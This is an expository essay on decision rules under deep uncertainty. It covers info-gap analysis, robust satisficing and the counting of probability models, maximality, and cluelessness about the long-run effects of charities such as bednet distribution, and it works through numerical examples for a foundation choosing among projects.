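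In many RDM studies, participants choose the test of robustness while framing the problem. This is reasonable when several tests favour the same plan, as they did for the combined climate policy, which had the smallest maximum regret and low regret over a wide range of futures. It is harder to defend when the tests disagree, as they do about the foundation's projects.

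## Info-gap analysis: how wrong an estimate can be before the choice fails

Robust Decision Making needs a range for each uncertain factor, and any range for effects centuries away is arbitrary. In info-gap analysis, the analyst instead takes a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before an action stops being good enough. The name refers to the gap between what a person knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed the method from a theory of mechanical reliability. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes this history and lists later uses in conservation, medicine and finance.

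### Sets that grow around an estimate

Suppose the foundation is comparing two new actions that have the same uncertain chance p of backfiring. Action 1 gains 10 units if it works and loses 40 if it backfires, so its expected value is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p. Action 2 gains 4 or loses 6, so its expected value is 4 − 10p. The foundation's best guess for p is 0.1, which makes Action 1 worth 5 and Action 2 worth 3.

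An info-gap analyst surrounds this guess with a family of sets U(h), each containing every possible p within h of 0.1. U(0) contains only 0.1, U(0.05) runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and each set contains all the smaller ones. Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty. He assigns no probabilities within the sets and does not claim to know how large the real error is.

The foundation also needs a requirement r, the lowest value it will accept. If V(a, p) is the value of action a when the chance of backfire is p, then

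robustness of a = the largest h for which V(a, p) ≥ r for every p in U(h).

If the action falls short of r even at the best guess, its robustness is zero. Both actions get worse as p rises, so the worst member of U(h) is 0.1 + h. At that value, Action 1 is worth 5 − 50h and Action 2 is worth 3 − 10h. Setting these equal to r gives a robustness of (5 − r)/50 for Action 1 and (3 − r)/10 for Action 2.

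| Requirement r | Robustness of Action 1 | Robustness of Action 2 | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Action 2 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Action 2 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |
| 2.8 | 0.044 | 0.02 | Action 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | Action 1 |

To meet a requirement of zero, an action must do at least as well as doing nothing. Action 1 breaks even at p = 0.2, so it meets this requirement as long as the estimate of p is off by no more than 0.1. Action 2 breaks even at p = 0.4, which allows an error of up to 0.3. A foundation that mainly wants to avoid doing harm would choose Action 2, despite its lower estimated value. The robustness curves cross at a requirement of 2.5, and a foundation that needs more than that would choose Action 1.

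Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, points out that an action has no robustness for achieving exactly its estimated value. If the foundation requires 5 from Action 1, the slightest increase in p could make the action fall short. He also measures an action's opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. For a windfall of 8, Action 1's opportuneness is 0.06, while Action 2 can never be worth more than 4.

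The choice depends heavily on the requirement, so it matters where the requirement comes from. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, an animal must find enough food before nightfall to survive the night. In the time left, its current site will certainly yield 1 unit of energy. Another site should yield about 1.1 but could yield less. If the animal needs 0.9 units, staying longer at the current site is more robust. If it needs 1.05, it should leave early, because the current site alone cannot keep it alive.

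The animal's requirement is whatever keeps it from starving. For a foundation worried about whether its effect will be good or bad, zero is a natural requirement, but no fact like starvation gives it a reason to require 1 or 4. The foundation must also decide how much robustness is enough, which Ben-Haim (2010), in *Frequently Asked Questions about info-gap decision theory*, treats as a value judgement.

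### When the more robust action is likelier to succeed

A robustness of 0.3 is not a probability. But Ben-Haim proved that, under certain conditions, the more robust of two actions is also the likelier to meet the requirement, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He calls these results proxy theorems. Apart from some technical details, the simplest one has two conditions:

- The result depends on a single uncertain number, and either always improves or always worsens as that number rises.
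- Neither the sets nor the number's real probability distribution depends on which action the person chooses.

The foundation's case meets both conditions. With a requirement of zero, Action 1 succeeds if p is at most 0.2, and Action 2 succeeds if p is at most 0.4. Action 2 therefore succeeds whenever Action 1 does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the distribution of p. This conclusion does not depend on the guess of 0.1, and any guess below 0.2 would give the same ranking.

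The second condition fails if each action has its own chance of backfiring. Suppose the best guess is 0.1 for both. Action 1 is a familiar kind of project whose true chance is certainly between 0.05 and 0.15, but Action 2 is untested and its true chance could be anything. Only Action 1 is then sure to have a positive expected value, although its robustness is still 0.1 and Action 2's is still 0.3.

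Another of Ben-Haim's theorems covers cases of this kind if the distributions for the two actions have the same form after rescaling. If the typical error is 0.02 for Action 1 and 0.2 for Action 2, Action 1 can tolerate 5 times its typical error and Action 2 only 1.5 times. Measured this way, Action 1 is both more robust and more likely to succeed. But to make this comparison, the foundation needs to know how reliable its two guesses are relative to each other.

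Ben-Haim's most general theorem requires "coherence", which means roughly that the sets reflect how the real distribution changes from one action to another. He argues that agents can come to use such sets without knowing the distribution, because those who happen to use them survive more often, so learning or natural selection favours these sets. Unlike an animal that looks for food every day, a foundation whose actions take centuries to play out does not get this kind of feedback.

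Even when a proxy theorem holds, the action that is more likely to succeed may not be the better one. Suppose p is 0 with probability two thirds and 0.3 with probability one third, which averages 0.1. Action 2 is then worth 4 or 1, so it always meets a requirement of zero. Action 1 is worth 10 or −5, so it fails a third of the time, but its average is higher, at 5 against 3. A foundation that wants to do as much good as possible has a reason to care about the extra 2 units, whereas extra food may be of no use to an animal that already has enough to survive.

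### The worst-case rule in another form

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap analysis since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proved that it is an instance of the worst-case rule, which ranks options by their lowest value. Ben-Haim had presented info-gap analysis as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty.

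In the proof, the decision is a game between the foundation and an opponent. The foundation picks an action and a horizon h, and the opponent then picks the worst p in U(h). The foundation scores h if the action still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. Suppose the requirement is zero. If the foundation picks Action 1 and h = 0.12, the opponent picks p = 0.22 and the foundation scores zero. The best score the foundation can guarantee is 0.1 with Action 1 and 0.3 with Action 2. These scores are the robustness of the two actions.

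Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice, but replies that the two methods can still lead to different actions because people normally apply the worst-case rule to a fixed range. If the foundation thinks p could be as high as 0.2, the worst values are 0 for Action 1 and 2 for Action 2, so the worst-case rule favours Action 2. But if the foundation needs at least 2.8, Action 1 is more robust. Ben-Haim adds that someone who cannot specify a range cannot use the worst-case rule, but may still know what result she needs.

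Sniedovich (2011) answers in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that the worst-case model in his proof always gives the same results as info-gap analysis. This settles the mathematical question. Ben-Haim is still right that the two methods, as people usually apply them, require different information, but that doesn't make the info-gap choice better. In the last example, the foundation gives up a guaranteed 2 units for a better chance of getting 2.8, which makes sense only if anything less than 2.8 is of little use to it.

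### A search around one guess

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that under deep uncertainty the estimate may be a wild guess, and the true value may be no more likely to be near it than anywhere else. Yet an info-gap analyst enlarges the sets only until the action first fails, and Sniedovich proves that possibilities further out do not affect the result. For example, Action 2 has a robustness of 0.3 whether p could be as high as 0.45 or as high as 1. If the true p is 0.6, Action 2 is worth −2 and Action 1 is worth −20, and the foundation could not have learned from the robustness figures of 0.3 and 0.1 whether an error that large was likely.

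Looking only near the estimate can also produce a bad ranking. Suppose an artificial Action 3 does harm if p is between 0.12 and 0.14 and good at every other value. Its robustness is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for Action 1, even though Action 1 does harm at every p above 0.2. Robust satisficing, as Mogensen and Thorstad define it, would favour Action 3 if it gave equal weight to equal intervals of p. Ben-Haim uses the same name for his own rule, which measures distance from an estimate.

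In other cases the ranking changes with the estimate. Sniedovich describes an investor who divides her money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If her guesses for the two assets are u₁ and u₂, and she treats errors in them alike, the most robust share for the first asset is

(u₁ − 10)/(u₁ + u₂ − 20).

With guesses of 16 and 14, she should put 60% of her money in the first asset. With guesses of 20 and 20, she should put in 50%. If the guesses always add up to 30, raising the first guess from 10 to 20 raises the first asset's share from 0% to 100%. Sniedovich asks why she should follow the advice based on one wild guess instead of another.

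The bednet donor has the same difficulty. In the earlier model of population effects, bednets are worth 1 + k. Suppose a family planning programme with the opposite effect on population is worth 2 − k. If the donor guesses that k is 0, the value of bednets turns negative only if her guess is off by more than 1, and the value of the programme only if it is off by more than 2. If she guesses that k is 1, these figures are reversed. A clueless donor has no reason to start from one guess rather than the other. The proxy theorem doesn't help her, because one action gets better as k rises and the other gets worse.

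Ben-Haim replies that his analysis is not local, because the sets usually grow without limit. This does not answer the objection, since the analyst ignores everything beyond the first failure. He also says that he asks how wrong the estimate can be, rather than assuming it is right. This reply is better, because Action 2 does have a positive expected value if the error is below 0.3, however poor the guess. But preferring the action that tolerates the larger error requires a further reason, such as a proxy theorem or evidence that small errors are more likely than large ones. Ben-Haim says explicitly that his sets contain no information about likelihood.

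Sniedovich thinks most of the cases that proxy theorems cover are trivial. He quotes Lior Davidovitch's 2009 Technion thesis, which concludes that strong versions of these theorems should be very rare when several quantities are uncertain. Ben-Haim also cites Davidovitch on how strict the theorems' conditions are, but argues that analysts can often combine many uncertain quantities into one. For example, a central bank may not know how the public forms its expectations of inflation and output. It can combine both uncertainties into a single number that affects future inflation in the same way whatever interest rate it sets. A donor could similarly add up all the distant effects of an action, but each action would have its own total, so the simplest theorem would not apply.

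Some researchers who study or use such methods have sided with Sniedovich. McCarthy, who had published info-gap studies himself, wrote in 2014 that the method "overstates the level of uncertainty that it accommodates" (quoted in Sniedovich 2022, *Review 1-2022*). McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their 2018 comparison of robustness measures because it assesses robustness only locally. A 2019 handbook on deep uncertainty nevertheless includes two chapters on it, and Ben-Haim (2024), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, still teaches it as a response to the same bias that GiveWell tries to avoid.

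### The distance to the break-even point

Sniedovich's criticism does not affect the break-even points, which are 0.2 for Action 1 and 0.4 for Action 2 whatever the foundation's guess. To decide whether Action 2 has a positive expected value, the foundation only needs to judge whether its chance of backfiring is below 40%. It may be able to do so from experience with similar projects, even if that experience doesn't support a precise figure. For instance, if the evidence allows any p between 0.05 and 0.3, Action 2 has a positive expected value throughout the range, while Action 1 does only when p is below 0.2.

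With two or more uncertain factors, the analyst must also choose a common scale for their errors, and this choice can change which action is more robust. Suppose both actions have the same additional distant effect k, with a best guess of zero, so that they are worth 10 − 50p + k and 4 − 10p + k. If an error of 1 unit in k counts as equal to an error of 0.1 in p, and h is the number of such errors allowed in each factor, the worst values are 5 − 6h and 3 − 2h. Action 1 then stays positive up to h = 0.83 and Action 2 up to h = 1.5, so Action 2 is more robust. If an error of 10 units in k counts as equal to an error of 0.1 in p, the worst values are 5 − 15h and 3 − 11h, the limits are 0.33 and 0.27, and Action 1 is more robust.

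In 2013, Hayes and colleagues listed arbitrary choices about how to model errors among the method's main weaknesses. The choice of scale is especially hard to justify for long-run effects, because there is no record of past errors to base it on. Leaving k out doesn't avoid the problem, because that assumes k is exactly zero. At the guessed value of p, a distant harm of more than 3 units would make Action 2 harmful on balance. Info-gap analysis can therefore show how far a listed factor would have to move, on a chosen scale, to reverse the sign of an action's overall effect, but it cannot show that the effect is positive once unlisted effects are counted.

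## Whether counting models makes sense

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a guess can be. On many other accounts of robustness, an option is better if it does well under more of the probability functions the evidence allows. In the foundation's case, A is the best option under P1, P2 and P3, B under P4 and C under P5, so A wins the count. But someone chose to describe the evidence with these five functions, and another description could produce a different winner.

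### What "more" means

Suppose an analyst replaces P4 with four functions that differ only in their assumptions about the future price of copper, which does not affect any of the projects. B is now best under four functions, A under three and C under one, so B wins the count, although the analyst has learned nothing about the projects. If she had split P5 in the same way instead, C would have won.

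She could correct this by giving each of the four copies a quarter of a vote. But P1, P2 and P3 might be three versions of one optimistic view. If they share a single vote, the three projects tie. The foundation needs to know which functions are copies before it can count them, and the list doesn't contain that information.

The difficulty is greater when the representor is infinite, as it is whenever the evidence allows a range of probabilities. The earlier action has an expected value of 12p − 2, where p is the probability of success and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Its expected value is positive when p is above 1/6. Saying that this holds under "most" of the functions requires a measure, which is a rule for assigning a size to each part of the set.

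An obvious measure treats equal intervals of p as equal in size, which gives the action a positive expected value under 78% of the functions. But the same probabilities can be expressed as odds against success, running from 9 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1, with the break-even point at 5 to 1. If equal intervals of these odds are equal in size, the share is 3.5/7.5, or 47%. Whether the action does well under most of the functions therefore depends on the units.

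### Weights that behave like probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad think that the intuitive case for robustness depends on such a measure. They object to the worst-case rule, the Hurwicz rule and maximality because one or two functions can settle the verdict even when many more point the other way. This objection makes sense only if it is meaningful to say that many more functions point one way than the other.

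Some early versions of the criterion openly relied on probabilities. Starr's domain criterion gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the states. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta (1972) considered planning problems in which an initial decision leaves some long-run plans open and closes off others. They defined a decision's robustness as the share of acceptable plans it leaves open. For example, building a small factory now has a robustness of 0.6 if it leaves open six of ten acceptable plans. They pointed out that choosing the most robust decision is equivalent to maximising expected value when every possibility has equal probability, an acceptable result counts as 1 and any other result counts as 0.

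Treating the measure as a probability leads to an objection that Savage pressed. Suppose the foundation thinks that exactly one of its five functions is correct and gives each a 20% chance. If the functions put the probability of a war at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the foundation's own probability of war should be the average, 0.3. The argument has two steps:

- If the foundation learned which function was correct, it should adopt that function's probability for the war.
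- Until it learns this, its probability should be the average of the probabilities it might adopt, weighted by the chance of adopting each.

The same reasoning applies to every other event, so the foundation ends up with one precise probability function, even though it began with five because it could not justify having just one. Mogensen and Thorstad find the principle behind the first step very plausible, though they note that it has critics.

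Savage's objection is especially awkward for Starr because Starr's weights imply the equal probabilities he wanted to avoid. If there are two states and every probability from 0 to 1 has equal weight, the average probability of each state is one half. With more states, symmetry again gives each state the same average.

### Members of a committee, not candidates for the truth

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robustness. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. On a common philosophical view, which they attribute to James Joyce among others, the probability functions in a representor are not such possibilities. On this view, the correct response to incomplete evidence is an imprecise state of belief, which the whole set of functions represents. No single function is correct, so a measure over the functions does not give the probability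 that each is correct.

The word "tall" works similarly. People could make it precise by setting the boundary at 180 centimetres, or 181, or 182, but nobody thinks one of these is the true boundary. If a man counts as tall under 70% of the reasonable boundaries, that doesn't mean he has a 70% chance of being tall.

This reply blocks the step from weights to a single probability function, but leaves open which weights to use. The foundation still has to decide whether four functions that differ only about copper count as one or as four. It also has to explain why the share of functions matters. An 80% probability that a project does good would clearly be important, but the foundation denies that the share is a probability, so it needs another reason to prefer a project favored by 80% of the functions to one favored by 60%. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that counting may seem attractive only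 because people go back to thinking of one function as the true one. They also observe that researchers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are correct ones to know.

The reply fails altogether when the count is over states of the world, because exactly one state is actual. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making usually count this way, reporting the share of simulated futures in which a plan meets its goals. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that such a share behaves like a uniform probability, and that the charge of "smuggling in probabilities via the back door" is harder to escape here. An analyst can say that the share describes only the futures she chose to run, but then a plan that succeeds in 90% of them is not a better choice than one that succeeds in 70% for that reason alone.

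### The threshold

Robust satisficing also requires choosing what value counts as good enough. The table shows how many of the original five functions give each project a satisfactory value.

| Requirement | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C |
| At least 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | B |
| At least 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |

A requirement above 1 and up to 5 selects B, one above 5 and up to 8 leaves A and B tied, and one above 8 and up to 100 selects A. The foundation can therefore select any of the three projects by adjusting the requirement, a number that describes neither the projects nor the evidence.

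With a high requirement, the pessimistic functions also have no effect on the count. No project is worth 10 under P4 or P5, so neither function supports any project, and the harm that A does under them doesn't count against it.

The usual arguments for satisficing give little help with setting the threshold. Herbert Simon, who made the idea famous, described people who examine options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. This saves them the effort of searching further, but the foundation already knows all its options. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that someone selling a house may accept a good price even when a better one is available at no extra cost. Mogensen and Thorstad don't want to defend such choices, and they look to voting theory instead.

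In their analogy with approval voting, the probability functions are voters and the projects are candidates. Voters can support every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't split the vote. With a fixed threshold, robust satisficing meets a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called alpha: an option that wins from a list still wins if other options are removed.

The condition protects against copies of candidates, but not against copies of voters, which here are the functions. In an election, a register determines who votes and prevents one citizen from being counted as four, but nothing similar determines how many functions the foundation should list. If A is satisfactory under some functions and B under others, copying the functions that favour A enough times will make A win, however well the method handles copies of A itself.

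Approval voting also discards information about how strongly people feel. This is reasonable with citizens, because nobody knows how to compare one person's enthusiasm with another's. But the foundation's functions all use the same units, so a gain of 100 under P1 is ten times a gain of 10 under P2. A method that kept this information would add up each project's expected values under all the functions and select the project with the highest total, which is equivalent to averaging with equal weights.

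### The baseline

Every value in the foundation's table is a comparison with doing nothing. On that comparison, C looks like the robust choice because it is the only project with a positive value under all five functions. Now suppose that a partner will fund B with the money if the foundation turns down the other projects. The alternative is then B instead of doing nothing, and the values are as follows.

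| Compared with B | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 30 | 2 | −25 | −57 |
| C | −10 | −8 | −7 | −4 | 4 |
| N | −12 | −10 | −8 | −5 | 3 |

Compared with B, C is an improvement under only one function, and A is an improvement under three. A foundation that counted the functions under which each action is an improvement would choose C if the alternative was doing nothing, and A if the alternative was B.

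C is also not better than A under every function, since A is far ahead under P1, P2 and P3. C counts as robust because it is better than N, but N is only one of the alternatives to C. The claim "This project is robustly good" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the project is robustly better than. This matters in practice because money that a foundation doesn't spend on one project is usually still available for others, and people who don't take one job usually take another.

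### Whether counting adds anything to expected value

A sceptic can accept all the foundation's figures and still ask what robustness adds. If the five functions get equal weights, the projects' expected values are 14 for A, 6.4 for B and 1.4 for C. Someone who maximises expected value chooses A, and has already taken P4 and P5 into account. Counting models is redundant if it also selects A, and if it selects B, as satisficing does with a threshold of 5, it lowers expected value by 7.6 units.

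As Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta observed about their own rule, counting the functions under which a project is worth at least 5 amounts, with equal weights, to maximising an average in which each function contributes either 1 or 0. A's 100 and B's 12 both count as 1, and A's −60 and B's −3 both count as 0, so the differences in size are lost. This is reasonable for a city that only needs enough water to get through the summer, but not for a foundation that wants to do as much good as possible.

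One way to defend B is to be averse to ambiguity, which means preferring options whose expected value varies less from one function to another. The standard deviation of each project's expected value across the five functions is about 54 for A, 5.2 for B and 0.5 for C. If the foundation subtracts a fifth of this as a penalty, the scores are about 3.1, 5.4 and 1.3, so B ranks first. Even a mild aversion favors B, which moves ahead of A once the penalty exceeds about 16% of the standard deviation.

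People are often averse to ambiguity. For example, they prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know. But this aversion is an attitude to uncertainty and doesn't show which project will do more good. Someone spending her own money is free to act on it, but it is less clear why the people a foundation could help should receive less in expectation because its staff dislike ambiguity.

The other defence is to reject the equal weights. If the foundation has no justified weights, 14 is not A's expected value, and A's lead of 7.6 units is an artefact of the weighting. This reply is fair, but it also removes the basis for counting, because "four functions out of five" gives each function the same weight, just as the average does. A foundation that rejects equal weights therefore can't use the count to support B.

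In some cases, though, the comparison needs no measure, because one action is satisfactory under every function under which any of its rivals is. At a threshold of 5, B is satisfactory under every function under which A is, and also under P4. B therefore comes out ahead however the foundation weights or splits the functions, provided P4 has some weight. The same is true of C at a threshold just above 0 and of A at a threshold of 10, though the choice of threshold still needs a justification.

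### Several choices in a row

A person who refuses precise weights can also have problems when she makes more than one decision. Adam Elga's 2010 example uses two bets on a claim H. One loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The other wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Together they pay $5 whether or not H is true.

Suppose the evidence allows any probability of H from 0.1 to 0.8. As the probability rises across this range, the expected value of the first bet falls from $12.50 to −$5, and that of the second rises from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality, a person may decline the first bet and then the second, and so give up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability function would never decline both, because the two expected values add up to $5, so at least one is positive and she would take that bet.

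Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, lists several replies by defenders. One is that maximality only permits the loss, while the worst-case rule can require one. Another is that each decision belongs to the person as she is at that time, and a loss spread over several times doesn't make any one decision irrational. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness.

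The most practical reply is to choose a whole plan in advance. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) describes the basic method, which is to list every strategy, each specifying what to do in every eventuality, and apply a rule such as maximality once to the full list. "Decline both bets" is then impermissible, because "accept both" is worth $5 more under every function. "Decline the first and accept the second" is still allowed. The drawback is that a person who has declined the first bet must accept the second, even though she could have declined it if it had been the only bet on offer. Her past choice limits what she may do now, although it no longer affects what she can win.

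The worst-case rule has a related problem with information. Pettigrew recounts I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who updates her probabilities in the standard way and maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. Someone who follows the worst-case rule has no such guarantee.

Suppose a fair coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. A person can take $40 for sure, or a bet that pays $100 if the coin shows heads. An unrelated claim, E, could have any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet has an expected value of $50 whatever the probability of E, so she takes it. Now a friend offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" E, meaning that it shows heads and E is true, or tails and E is false.

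If she hears that they match, her probability of heads becomes her probability of E, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If she hears that they don't match, it becomes one minus that probability, which has the same range. Either way, the lowest expected value of the bet drops to $10, and she switches to the sure $40. She can foresee this, so before the friend speaks, not knowing is worth $50 to her and knowing is worth $40. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $10 to stay ignorant.

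Robust satisficing can produce the same reversal. Suppose she requires $40, gives equal weight to equal intervals of the probability of E, and breaks ties by rejecting any option that is worse under every function. Before the message, both options are satisfactory under every function, and she takes the bet because it is worth $10 more. After either message, the bet is satisfactory under only 62.5% of the functions, so she takes the money.

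A plan solves this problem too. The plan "take the bet whatever my friend tells me" is worth $50 under every function, so she has no reason to avoid the message if she will stick to it. But sticking to the plan means taking a bet that her rule would reject if she considered it afresh.

### Rules that do not recommend themselves

A rule passes Pettigrew's 2023 test if a person who used it to choose among rules could choose that same rule. Most rules for sets of probabilities failed. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) reach a more limited conclusion about the Liberal rule and maximality. These two rules often permit several options, so a person can follow them in many ways, and only some of those ways fail the test. Picking at random among the permitted options often fails.

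An example from Pettigrew's lecture shows why. A person will have the chance to buy a bet that pays £10 if a tennis player wins. She doesn't yet know the price, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. Suppose her probabilities of a win run from 0.3 to 0.7. Under both rules, she must buy if the price is below £3 and refuse if it is above £7. In between, she may do either.

If she tosses a coin for the prices in between, her expected gain is 5r − 1.45 pounds, where r is the true probability of a win. If she instead buys whenever the price is below £5, her expected gain is 5r − 1.25 pounds. The second method is better by 20 pence for every value of r, so maximality rules out the coin toss. She does better by picking one probability from the range and using it for every price.

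Pettigrew and his co-authors find that people who follow these rules often have to choose one probability function and act on it in every decision they might face. They wonder how this differs from a permissive form of expected utility theory, in which a person may adopt any of several functions and then maximises expected value. For the foundation, choosing P1, P2 or P3 would mean funding A, choosing P4 would mean funding B, and choosing P5 would mean funding C. A project's performance under the other four functions would no longer matter.

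A defender can say that her rule applies only to ordinary decisions, not to the choice of a rule. Pettigrew and his co-authors answer that people propose these rules for every kind of decision, and that every choice between ways of deciding has the same structure as some ordinary choice. The earlier defence is better, that a clueless person may have no precise probabilities for the decisions she will face. Passing the test is also weak evidence for a rule, because a rule that permits everything passes.

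The paper examines the worst-case rule, the Liberal rule and maximality, but no rule that counts functions. The tennis bet shows that counting rules can fail as well. Suppose the person requires an expected gain of at least 60 pence and gives equal weight to equal intervals of probability. Refusing the bet never meets the requirement, and buying it at any price below £6.40 meets the requirement under some functions, so she buys at any such price. Before she knows the price, this policy meets the requirement under about 72% of the functions, while buying only below £5 meets it under 82.5%. If she applied the counting rule to policies, she would therefore reject the policy that results from applying it at each price. This failure disappears if the requirement is zero. Refusing then always meets the requirement, so she buys only at prices below £3, where buying is better under every function,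 and this policy also meets the requirement under every function.

### The versions that survive

Maximality avoids most of these difficulties. It needs no measure, because it rules out an option only if another is better under every function, and splitting a function into copies can't change that. It also needs no threshold, and no fixed baseline because it compares every pair of options. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) grounds maximality and the Liberal rule in conditions on choices alone, so a person can assess either rule by asking whether she accepts those conditions. Applied to whole plans, maximality also excludes the certain loss in Elga's example. But in the foundation's case it rules out only doing nothing, and leaves A, B and C all permissible.

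Satisficing still works without a measure when one option is satisfactory wherever its rivals are and in some further cases. The choice then depends entirely on the threshold. If the foundation's only requirement is to do more good than it would by doing nothing, C is the only project that meets it under every function. That gives the foundation a coherent reason to choose C, but only if it doesn't mind giving up the larger gains that B offers under four functions and A under three.

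Counting states of the world can be justified as a form of expected value. If an analyst can defend assigning equal probabilities to her futures, and cares only whether a plan reaches its target, she should choose the plan that succeeds in the most futures. Counting the probability functions in a representor is defensible only if someone can justify a measure over them that isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad show that such a measure is possible, but not which one is right. For long-run effects, the evidence doesn't even determine how finely to divide the functions, so the fact that more models favour an option is not yet a reason to prefer it.

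## What happens when one possible model dissents

Under maximality, one option excludes another only if it is better under every function, so no counting is needed and a single exception blocks the exclusion. Project C is better than doing nothing (N) under all five of the foundation's functions, so maximality excludes N. Suppose the foundation then thinks of a way all three projects could do slight harm, such as drawing staff away from a local hospital, and adds a sixth function, P6, that gives this possibility a lot of weight.

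| Option | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | −20 | −60 | −5 |
| B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

N is the best option under P6, so maximality now allows all four options. It would still allow N if C lost only a thousandth of a unit under P6, or if C gained a million units under each of the other functions. Adding a function to a representor can remove a unanimous verdict but never create one. A foundation that keeps discovering new considerations will therefore tend to have fewer unanimous verdicts, unless it also learns enough to rule out some of its old functions.

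P6 hardly affects most of the other rules. A still has the smallest maximum regret, and B still reaches a threshold of 5 under the most functions. But the worst-case rule now selects N instead of C.

Maximality treats C and N as what philosophers call incomparable, not as equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to C would make it better than N. But if C were worth half a unit more under every function, it would still lose half a unit under P6, so maximality would still allow both options.

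### Bednets and wishes

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies this reasoning to the advice of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. It compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to ill children. According to *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, the Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about every $5,000 it receives, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average wish. If only these direct effects counted, the Against Malaria Foundation would clearly be the better choice.

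But as Greaves noted, bednets also change the size of the population. Mogensen argues that the evidence about the later effects is too weak to support a single probability function. If so, some reasonable functions favour Make-A-Wish, and maximality allows a donor to choose either charity.

Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory gives serious weight to the long term, reflects the depth of our uncertainty and supports the usual ranking of charities. He doesn't recommend funding wishes. A reader can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of these three commitments, or by finding a better rule than maximality.

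In the comments on Pablo's *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (2019), a forum post announcing the paper, Halstead objected that the argument proves too much. Smoking also has uncertain effects on a person's life, since it might make them look cool and help them find a good partner, but it is still irrational to smoke. Max Daniel replied that people know far more about their own future wellbeing. They see how their choices turn out and can often correct them, for example by leaving a bad job, but someone who saves a drowning child can do nothing about it if the child grows up to be a dictator. He also called impartial goodness "freaking weird", because a small side effect on technology or the risk of extinction could matter more than everything else an action does.

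Halstead also thought that Mogensen exaggerated how hard the evidence is to interpret. Mogensen had said that studies of how saving lives affects birth rates use different methods and are hard to combine, but economists have views about which methods to trust. Those views could narrow the range of estimates for population size, but not for the effects of population size on later centuries.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

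The effects in Mogensen's example are ones that people can name. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness* complains that he understates our uncertainty by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni's argument relies on these. As DiGiovanni summarised it in June 2026, it has three premises:

- To justify preferring one action to another for its total consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
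- If the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no such grounds, and no grounds for calling the two actions equal either.
- Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of the consequences of every pair of actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences, considered impartially. People may still have other reasons to act, such as promises or loyalty to friends.

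DiGiovanni supports the third premise with a model that produces a range of expected values. Suppose a donor considers the larger population that bednets might produce. This crude category includes futures in which the extra people speed up medical research, which she values at 10, and futures in which they make wars over resources more likely, which she values at −10. If the evidence allows any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first kind, the expected value of this effect lies between −4 and 4. Adding a direct benefit of 1 gives a range from −3 to 5.

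The donor must also include a catch-all hypothesis that covers every future she hasn't thought of. If she allows it to contribute anything from −2 to 2, the total lies between −5 and 7, so bednets do good under some functions in her set and harm under others.

DiGiovanni argues that zero is one of many defensible values for the catch-all, without claiming that the catch-all is bad on balance. The assumption that unknown benefits and harms cancel out is less plausible here than in the case of the old lady crossing the road, where every imagined effect had an equally plausible opposite. DiGiovanni's reason is that the considerations people have already discovered are evidence about those they haven't. A donor who learns of one unexpected harm from bednets should perhaps expect more, but it is unclear how many. She also tends to notice possibilities that interest her or that her friends discuss.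 These biases could make bednets look better or worse than they are, and she doesn't know their overall direction.

Dividing the future into finer categories is of limited help. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and twenty produce more than a million. Each category needs its own probability and value, and each still contains possibilities that nobody has imagined.

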